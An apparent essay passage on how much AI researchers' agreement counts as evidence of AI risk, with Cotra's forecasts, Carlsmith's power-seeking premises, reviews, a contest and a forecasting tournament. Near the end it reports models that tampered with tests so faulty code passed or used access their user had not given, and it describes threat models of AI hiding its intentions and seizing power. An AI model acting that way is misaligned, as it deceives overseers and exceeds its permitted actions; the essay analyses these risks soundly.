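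Still, even a moderate correlation makes unanimous mistakes far more common. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. If the hidden variables that determine whether each adviser is right have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5, about once in 67. The advisers in the paper are AI systems, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

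### Can a borrowed opinion count?

The example treats people as instruments with fixed error rates. Philosophers differ somewhat on what a person has to do for their agreement to count as evidence. One test case for their accounts is a researcher who reads *Superintelligence*, spends a month trying to refute its argument, fails, and later gets a grant from Open Philanthropy.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from them after you have heard from the guru tells you nothing new. Goldman proves that a follower who adopts the guru's opinion only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds no evidence by agreeing if they are just as likely to adopt the opinion when it is false as when it is true. In that case, the second factor in the joint likelihood ratio is 1. Goldman calls such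 a person a "non-discriminating reflector."

An opinion can add evidence without being fully independent, as long as the person is more likely to share the guru's belief when it is true than when it is false. One of Goldman's examples is someone who listens to another person's reasons, thinks of objections the other never considered, and finds that the objections fail. The researcher did almost exactly this with Bostrom's book, so her agreement counts by this standard.

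How much her agreement counts as evidence depends on which mistakes she could have found. In 2014 she could check whether Bostrom's conclusions followed from his premises, but not whether a future superintelligence would resist being switched off. If the argument was wrong about that, she would probably have accepted it anyway, so her agreement on that point is no better evidence than a follower's.

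Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's reasoning, arguing that the principle behind it is not true in general, that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples are unconvincing. But the result holds in the simple case where you have already heard the guru and know how the follower forms opinions. It is harder to apply when you are unsure whether someone is a follower, as is usually the case with researchers.

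Kelly (2010) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that if a very large number of reliable people independently examine the same evidence, their verdict can matter so much that your own reading of the evidence hardly counts. But he warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." His example is the old argument that God must exist because almost everyone believes it. Billions of believers who influenced one another, or learned from the same sources, might be weaker evidence than a handful who reached the belief separately.

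Kelly does not think that people who adopt their teachers' opinions are less reliable. If the teacher is better at judging arguments, the student may be right more often. But once you know what the teacher thinks, the student's belief is not additional evidence. The same applies to two people who haven't influenced each other. If you know that they will respond to the same evidence in the same way, their answers count as one piece of evidence.

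On this view, the researcher's month of work counts as evidence to the extent that she might have reacted differently from Bostrom's other readers. If they all had similar training and habits of thought, it may add little. Kelly also argues that people who overlook this dependence give too much weight to opinions and too little to the arguments themselves. Someone who can follow Bostrom's argument is probably better off reading it than counting how many grantees accept it.

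According to Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that agreement can carry weight even when the belief came from someone else, provided the person relied on that source autonomously. This means assessing how reliable the source is, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the new belief with what they already know. Parroting carries no weight, but in her view this is because it is irrational, and no special principle about dependence is needed to explain it. The researcher who tried to refute Bostrom is clearly autonomous.

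Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the way it walks. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn judges a particular chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. The chicken is equally likely to be either, because the millions of opinions all come from one method. Safety researchers who all apply the same analogies and handle small probabilities in the same way could be in a similar position, however carefully each of them thinks.

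For Barnett, the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether you could have predicted it. If you were certain that Chad would agree with Beth, his agreement adds no evidence once you know her view. Suppose Beth answers exam questions correctly five times out of six. If Chad copies her answer blindly, your confidence in it stays at 83%. If he works independently, is equally reliable and gives the same answer, it rises to 96%. If he copies the answer but checks it, and would catch half of Beth's mistakes, his agreement raises your confidence to 91%, provided that he never changes a correct answer. Checking a borrowed answer can therefore add more than half as much confidence as finding it independently.

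Barnett also discusses a person persuaded by someone else's argument, which fits the researcher better than copying does. He suggests asking how likely she was to accept a good argument and how likely she was to accept a bad one, leaving aside the fact that she did accept this one. If Bostrom's prose would have convinced her whether or not the argument was good, her agreement adds little. A month spent looking for mistakes suggests that it wouldn't have, but a record of rejecting other fashionable arguments would be better evidence.

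If a researcher trusted Bostrom after checking his reputation rather than his argument, her agreement would be evidence about his reliability but would add no evidence about AI. Some people in the field may have relied on him, or on Open Philanthropy, in this way.

*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) approaches the question through Condorcet's jury theorem. The classical theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that votes are independent given the correct answer. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. But this independence fails if anything besides the truth influences several voters. For example, sunny weather might make a whole jury more lenient, and a rare false result from a pregnancy test can mislead every doctor on a team.

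Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore hold these common causes fixed, as well as the truth. They call a problem easy if the shared evidence and circumstances make each voter likely to be right, and hard if they make each voter likely to be wrong. As the group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the problem is easy, rather than certainty.

The example with one argument has this structure. The problem is easy if the argument looks persuasive and the risk is serious, or if neither is true. For someone who starts with a 20% probability that the risk is serious, the probability of an easy problem is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 64%. A single researcher is right 61% of the time, and the majority of an enormous field would be right at most 64% of the time.

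The researcher's month of checking makes it less likely that she misread Bostrom. But if the book itself is misleading, she can only find out by using knowledge from outside it, such as her own understanding of how machine learning works. This is one reason to give more weight to a check by someone with a different background.

None of the four accounts makes her agreement worthless, but only Barnett's deals naturally with the grant, because he asks what you could have predicted. If you found her name in a list of grantees, and the funder gives money only to people who agree with it, you already knew she would agree. Her agreement is better evidence if you had followed her work since before she opened the book, because then you didn't already know what she would say.

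### Convinced before, recruited by, or dissenting despite the grant

A grant cannot have caused a belief its recipient already held, though it can make others more likely to encounter that belief. Yudkowsky and Bostrom held their views before they were funded, but much of the argument comes from them, so someone who has already weighed it should not count their agreement again. The opinions of people such as the researcher who tried to refute the book are more useful as evidence.

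The best way to measure agreement among researchers would be to choose a sample without looking at their opinions or later funding. One could, for example, list everyone who had published a detailed assessment of Bostrom's argument by the end of 2015 and count how many accepted it. The list would still miss people who thought the argument didn't deserve one.

A grantee's agreement is weaker evidence if they entered the field through a course that Open Philanthropy paid for. Suppose the course persuades 60% of its students if the argument is good and 50% if it is bad. One student's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a second student's adds less, because both had the same teachers and reading list. The two percentages might be further apart if the course also assigned the strongest criticism. An organizer could test whether students can tell good arguments from bad ones by giving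 them a polished argument with a known flaw and counting how many notice it.

Some recruits, though, go on to run experiments or find mistakes in earlier work. If their results could have come out differently, those results are evidence in their own right, no matter who paid for the course. They don't make the opinion the recruit started with any stronger as evidence.

A grantee who openly doubts the danger is more informative than one who agrees. In the example, one researcher's disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.26/0.58, or about 0.45, and lowers a 20% probability to 10%. If the researcher is a grantee, and the funder accepts only one in five people who disagree, the ratio falls to about 0.37 and the probability to 8.5%. Disagreement among grantees would be very rare if the argument looked persuasive, so even one case is more surprising.

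Grantees may also hide their doubts for fear of losing money. If half of those who disagree pretend to agree, the likelihood ratio for one agreement drops from 1.76 to 1.23. The ratio for an open disagreement stays at 0.45, because the pretense halves the chance of open disagreement whether or not the risk is serious.

Medicine offers a comparison. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. These figures don't show whether the companies influenced the researchers, chose sympathetic ones or had better drugs to test. Whatever the reason, a negative company-funded report is unusual enough to deserve attention.

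One dissenter alongside nine grantees who agree changes much less. In the example, the joint ratio is still almost exactly 2, because one researcher in ten disagrees even with an argument that looks persuasive. But the dissenter's reasons can matter far more than the number who agree. If they show that Bostrom's argument would look just as persuasive in a world without the danger, the 0.4 becomes 0.8, the ratio for the whole group falls to 1, and the nine agreements no longer support the claim.

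### Do skeptics get the same discount?

Skeptics also read one another, and many of them work for companies that profit from AI, so the same discount applies to their agreement. If a thousand skeptics all rely on one objection, and it is twice as likely to look persuasive when the risk isn't serious as when it is, together they can only halve the odds that the risk is serious. Ten researchers who rely on Bostrom's argument can double those odds. If the argument and the objection are conditionally independent, the two effects cancel out, and a person who started at 20% remains at 20%.

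Kelly applies this point to both sides of a dispute, using an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford almost all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. This pattern could hardly be a coincidence, since each group learned the reasons for its view from admired teachers. Kelly thinks Cohen should give much less weight to the number of philosophers on either side.

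Employers, like funders, can select people for their views. If an AI company hires only people who don't expect its products to cause a catastrophe, the agreement of its staff has a likelihood ratio of 1, like that of the ten selected grantees. An employee's public statement that the products are dangerous deserves extra weight for the same reason a grantee's dissent does.

The same rule can still lead to different discounts for machine learning researchers and safety researchers. Machine learning researchers work for many universities and companies, and few chose the field because of an opinion about AI risk, so selection is probably a smaller problem for them. But many had barely thought about the danger before anyone asked them about it, and independence doesn't help if the separate opinions contain no information. Most safety researchers have thought about it a great deal, but they are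 more likely to share sources and a funder.

Barnett shows that agreement between two people can be stronger evidence than it would be if they were independent. This happens when each is reliable but they seldom make the same mistake, because they have different strengths or look for chances to disagree. In his extreme case, Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six and are never wrong about the same question, so they are certainly right whenever they agree. Few real pairs come close to this. But if a worried safety researcher and a skeptical engineer tried to refute each other and still agreed on something about the danger, their agreement would be better evidence than that of another hundred people on either side who had read the same book.

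## What later studies and observations add to the 2016 case

Open Philanthropy has re-examined its 2016 case several times, and outside forecasters and AI laboratories have added evidence. Each piece raises the questions of who produced it, who paid for it, and how much it draws on Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's original arguments.

### A forecast based on brains

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing AI models with brains. She asked when someone could afford to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do. Karnofsky later explained her method to a general audience in *Forecasting transformative AI*.

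Developers train a model by having it attempt a task an enormous number of times, so the cost depends on the model's size and the length of each attempt. Cotra assumed the model would need to be about ten times as big as a human brain, in case artificial brains are less efficient. A person can recognize a cat in a photo in about a second, but writing a scientific paper can take months, so a million attempts at a paper would cost vastly more. At 2021 prices, training such a model on the longest tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars. It would cost less if the model could learn the work in short pieces, such as one good sentence at a time. Reviewers disputed this part of the method most.

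Cotra then projected cheaper computing, better algorithms and bigger budgets to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She combined several estimates of the computing power needed, including one that counted the calculations in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history. She put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

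Open Philanthropy paid for this work. Cotra took her figures for the brain from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith and relied on Christiano, one of the technical advisers in 2016, for some of the evidence on algorithms. But she took little from MIRI or FHI. Yudkowsky thought her whole method was flawed, and most of the FHI staff who made forecasts in 2017 expected AI about 20 years sooner than she did.

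Karnofsky's 2016 estimate depended on an unpublished list of open problems, but Cotra published her model, which let outsiders find her mistake. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the mistake to the growth rate of effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it). Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate gives an increase of about 600-fold and the second about 140,000-fold.

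The main reason was that algorithms became about three times as efficient every year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected an improvement of about 30%. Cotra had relied mostly on one paper about image recognition, and warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

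Cotra's forecasts moved the same way. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her forecasts changed partly because she now thought an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. She has since joined METR, which measures the difficulty of AI tasks by how long they take a human expert. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that the software forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

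Her report therefore supports Karnofsky's "at least 10%", and its largest known error made its forecast too late. Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s were too late, but he expected researchers to replace deep learning with something new, which has not happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2016, Karnofsky said little about why nobody would stop a misbehaving AI system before it caused a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the most thorough attempt to fill that gap. Carlsmith considered systems that outperform the best people at powerful tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans. He estimated the probability of each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. The table compares his estimates with those of Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report while at FHI,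 and a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions).

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Garfinkel | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 30% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 58% |
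| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.4% | 1% |

(The superforecasters' column multiplies to only 0.2%. The 1% is the group's figure for the whole argument, and a median of products need not equal the product of the medians.)

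Carlsmith raised his overall risk estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had always called the estimate unstable. Low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood.

His report is more useful for changing the argument so that it no longer depends on a sudden leap in ability or a single machine that gets ahead of everyone. Companies might use a system they don't fully trust because it is profitable and a less careful competitor would use it anyway. A system with long-term goals might also behave well for years, until it could seize power without too much risk. These are reasons people might fail to stop a dangerous AI, though each is disputable.

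Carlsmith was also more careful than GiveWell had been in 2015 about comparing AI with human evolution. He pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice.

But Carlsmith kept Bostrom's claim that power is useful for almost any goal, and he cited Yudkowsky and Bostrom first among those who had raised the worry. Beckstead guided the project, and the people who gave input included Karnofsky, Dewey, Muehlhauser, Christiano and Steinhardt, as well as Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. Many of the people behind the 2016 decision therefore also helped re-examine it. Carlsmith acknowledged that the people he talked to most about AI were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, and that he was too.

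He could still have concluded that the argument failed, and he found real weaknesses in it. His conclusion is therefore somewhat better evidence than the agreement of another reader of *Superintelligence*, but he is not an outside source.

### Too low or too high?

Yudkowsky thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is far too low. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he accuses Carlsmith of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". If you break a prediction into many steps and hesitate to give any of them a very high probability, the product will be small even if the prediction is sound. For example, six steps at 80% each multiply to about 26%.

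Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by reducing the argument to three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in six premises. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide steps that all have to happen.

Garfinkel's experience suggests that the effect is real. In a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said he was surprised that his answers came to 0.4%, because he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent.

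Yudkowsky considers both Cotra's dates and Carlsmith's probability badly wrong, so Open Philanthropy's staff clearly did not copy their numbers from MIRI. He also recalls staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the funder's view and would affect MIRI's chances of a grant. Carlsmith wrote his report for the funder's "Worldview Investigations" project, but when he posted it as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he described the views as his own. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had no institutional view on AI and that its program staff often disagreed, though the two reports could still have influenced its grants.

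### What Garfinkel and the other reviewers doubted

Open Philanthropy asked a varied group to review Carlsmith's report, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) includes reviews by Soares of MIRI, the AI researcher Neel Nanda and the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace. Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, which is 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. Soares objected that Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. If people instead have to get several difficult things right to avoid one, multiplying the probabilities of those successes makes safety look unlikely.

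Garfinkel had been questioning the classic arguments for several years. In his review he doubted the claim that almost any goal leads a machine to seek power, at least as Carlsmith stated it. He was also skeptical of the comparison with human evolution and wary of describing AI systems as having "objectives" at all. He thought developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power, which helps explain the 15% probability he gave the third premise.

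Carlsmith partly agreed with this last point. He thought training strongly against any power-seeking that developers can observe might help a lot. He was less sure that developers would observe it, because a system might hide what it would do later.

Garfinkel and other critics also said that the case for AI risk had shifted over time. Carlsmith saw some truth in this, but he thought the case still rested on the same basic idea, that very capable artificial agents with bad objectives might have reasons to take power from people.

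That is a fair answer, since people can repair an argument without abandoning its conclusion. It would be less convincing if defenders kept the conclusion regardless of whether the premises held, but Carlsmith wrote that he would be a lot less worried, at least about the next half-century, if even one of his premises turned out false.

Another dispute was about planning. Garfinkel compared two versions of AlphaGo, one that simulates possible moves before choosing and one that uses a trained network to pick a move immediately. He thought only the first clearly plans, because it finds better moves when given more computing time. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a large enough network might learn to simulate moves internally. Garfinkel agreed that this was conceivable with a huge number of layers, but thought eight layers were far too few.

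Since 2024, developers have built language models that give better answers when they use more computing power on a question, without further training. By Garfinkel's own test, these models plan, which weakens his doubt and makes Carlsmith's first two premises more likely. It does not show that models that plan will seek power.

The most informative reviews came from 21 superforecasters whom the company Good Judgment recruited in 2023 with Open Philanthropy's money. They gave the first three premises a combined probability of about 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but gave the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Compared with Carlsmith, they thought people were more likely to build dangerous systems and far more likely to stop them in time. They also doubted that a permanent loss of human power would necessarily be a catastrophe.

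Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he did not know how far to trust them on questions decades away. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. This last reason is partly sound, because disagreement you expected should not change your mind much. But he had also admitted how selected his own circle was, which is a reason to take outsiders seriously.

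### A prize for disagreeing

In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its staff's minds on two questions (Open Philanthropy 2023). The first was how likely AGI is by January 1, 2043. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe is, if AGI arrives by 2070, because people lose control of it.

An anonymous panel of employees, including some who worked on global health, judged the entries. Two thirds of the score depended on whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts. The panelists' initial probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second.

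Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported that the contest had 135 entries and six winners. Two entries won first prizes of $50,000 each. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that evolution provides no evidence for a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly increase but its good behavior does not carry over. Pope challenged a comparison similar to the ones GiveWell had taken from Yudkowsky and Bostrom in 2015.

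David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that there is less than a 1% chance that AI systems will, by default, pretend to share their developers' goals. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. On the whole, the winners were more skeptical of the danger than the judges were.

Open Philanthropy had asked for challenges to its view and chose six of them, so their success is not evidence that most entrants were skeptics. The essays did not change the judges' views very much, and Schukraft stressed that the judges did not endorse every argument or conclusion. But the contest shows that a funder convinced of the danger was willing to reward people who disputed it.

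The prizes only partly address the worry that Open Philanthropy's money crowds such people out. They came to about half a percent of what it spent on AI safety that year, and a researcher can't build a career on the chance of winning $50,000 for an essay.

### The forecasting tournament

Along with the contest results, Open Philanthropy announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview." In the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another.

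The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

Open Philanthropy did not fund the tournament specifically. In December 2022, after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research. Its support therefore can't explain the low forecasts, and that support continued after the institute got an unwelcome result.

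In its next project, the institute paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group's final median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Learning the answer to the best single question they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

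The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the skeptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong. The skeptics had heard the arguments at length, so ignorance of Bostrom can't explain their low numbers for this century.

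The tournament's participants expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which the median AI expert had expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' views on AI, but it does not show that their low estimate of the danger was wrong. The 21 superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were more confident than he was that powerful systems would arrive, and still put the risk lower.

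### Models that go beyond their instructions

In 2016 nobody could observe an AI system with anything like general abilities. By 2025 and 2026, laboratories and government institutes were regularly testing such systems and finding that some pursued the wrong goal or exceeded their instructions. A model might tamper with tests to make a faulty program appear to work, or finish a task by using access its user had not given it.

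These observations hold regardless of who predicted them. A reader who has never heard of MIRI can check the records to see whether a model changed a file its user had told it to leave alone. AI companies and governments paid for much of the testing, and the companies have little reason to invent faults in their own products.

What researchers test for may still depend on the original arguments. They check whether models resist being switched off, partly because Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Bostrom predicted that they would. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, which come partly from Bostrom. It is normal in science to test what a theory predicts. But if researchers try a hundred artificial situations and describe the five in which a model misbehaves, readers also need to know about the other 95.

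The original arguments also influence what people conclude from the results. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe might put the chance of early models misbehaving in this way at 95% if the catastrophe will happen, and at 80% if developers will correct the problem in time. Seeing the misbehavior would raise their estimate of catastrophe only to 23%, while seeing none would lower it to 6%.

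The worried researchers' prediction has therefore held up when it could have proved wrong. This adds little to the case for a catastrophe, but it gives much more support to the narrower claim that machines can pursue a goal their makers did not intend, which has now been observed.

### A skeptical reading

A skeptic can accept all these observations and find them reassuring. The tests caught the behavior before it did serious damage, and companies want to fix it because customers don't want a model that cheats. Carlsmith himself expected a good number of such warnings before any really damaging failure, and counted them among the reasons his fourth premise might be false. A model that tampers with a test may also have no aim beyond passing it.

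In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions the mathematical results that some researchers cite to argue that artificial agents will seek power. He lists two policy reports that defend concern about AI, Carlsmith's and Cotra's, and both came from Open Philanthropy.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, only a central figure in Yudkowsky. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the question too. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the philosopher who wrote about dependent beliefs.)

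The charge in their title is fair when someone treats a model's bad behavior as proof of danger and its good behavior as a sign that it is hiding something. Good and bad behavior can't both raise the probability of a catastrophe, just as agreement with the 2015 open letter and careless signing of it couldn't both confirm the danger.

It is less fair to Carlsmith, who wrote out a complete argument with a probability for each step. He chose 2070 as his date because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see whether he was right. But most of his later premises can't be tested soon. If no AI system has caused a trillion dollars of damage by 2035, that will be reassuring but will hardly settle whether one could do so later.

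### The five premises now

The new evidence has strengthened some of Karnofsky's premises much more than others.

| 2016 premise | Later support that does not come from MIRI or FHI | What still rests on the original reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI may come soon | The abilities of current models and the measured growth in computing power and algorithms | Very little |
| It could cause a catastrophe by accident | Tests in which models pursue the wrong goal or exceed their instructions | That more capable systems would seek power, and that people would fail to stop them |
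| It could cause a catastrophe through misuse | Little from these studies | Very little, since the premise came from elsewhere |
| Few people work on these risks | None; many more people and donors are now involved | Nothing |
| People can do useful work now | Researchers can try out remedies on models that actually misbehave | Whether those remedies would work on far more capable systems |

The studies barely examined misuse. Carlsmith excluded cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, and the contest's second question was only about losing control of an AI. Open Philanthropy's re-examinations therefore concentrated on loss of control, the premise that owed most to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Carlsmith improved the argument for that premise, but he still relied on Bostrom's idea about power to argue that an untrustworthy system could lead to a permanent loss of human control.
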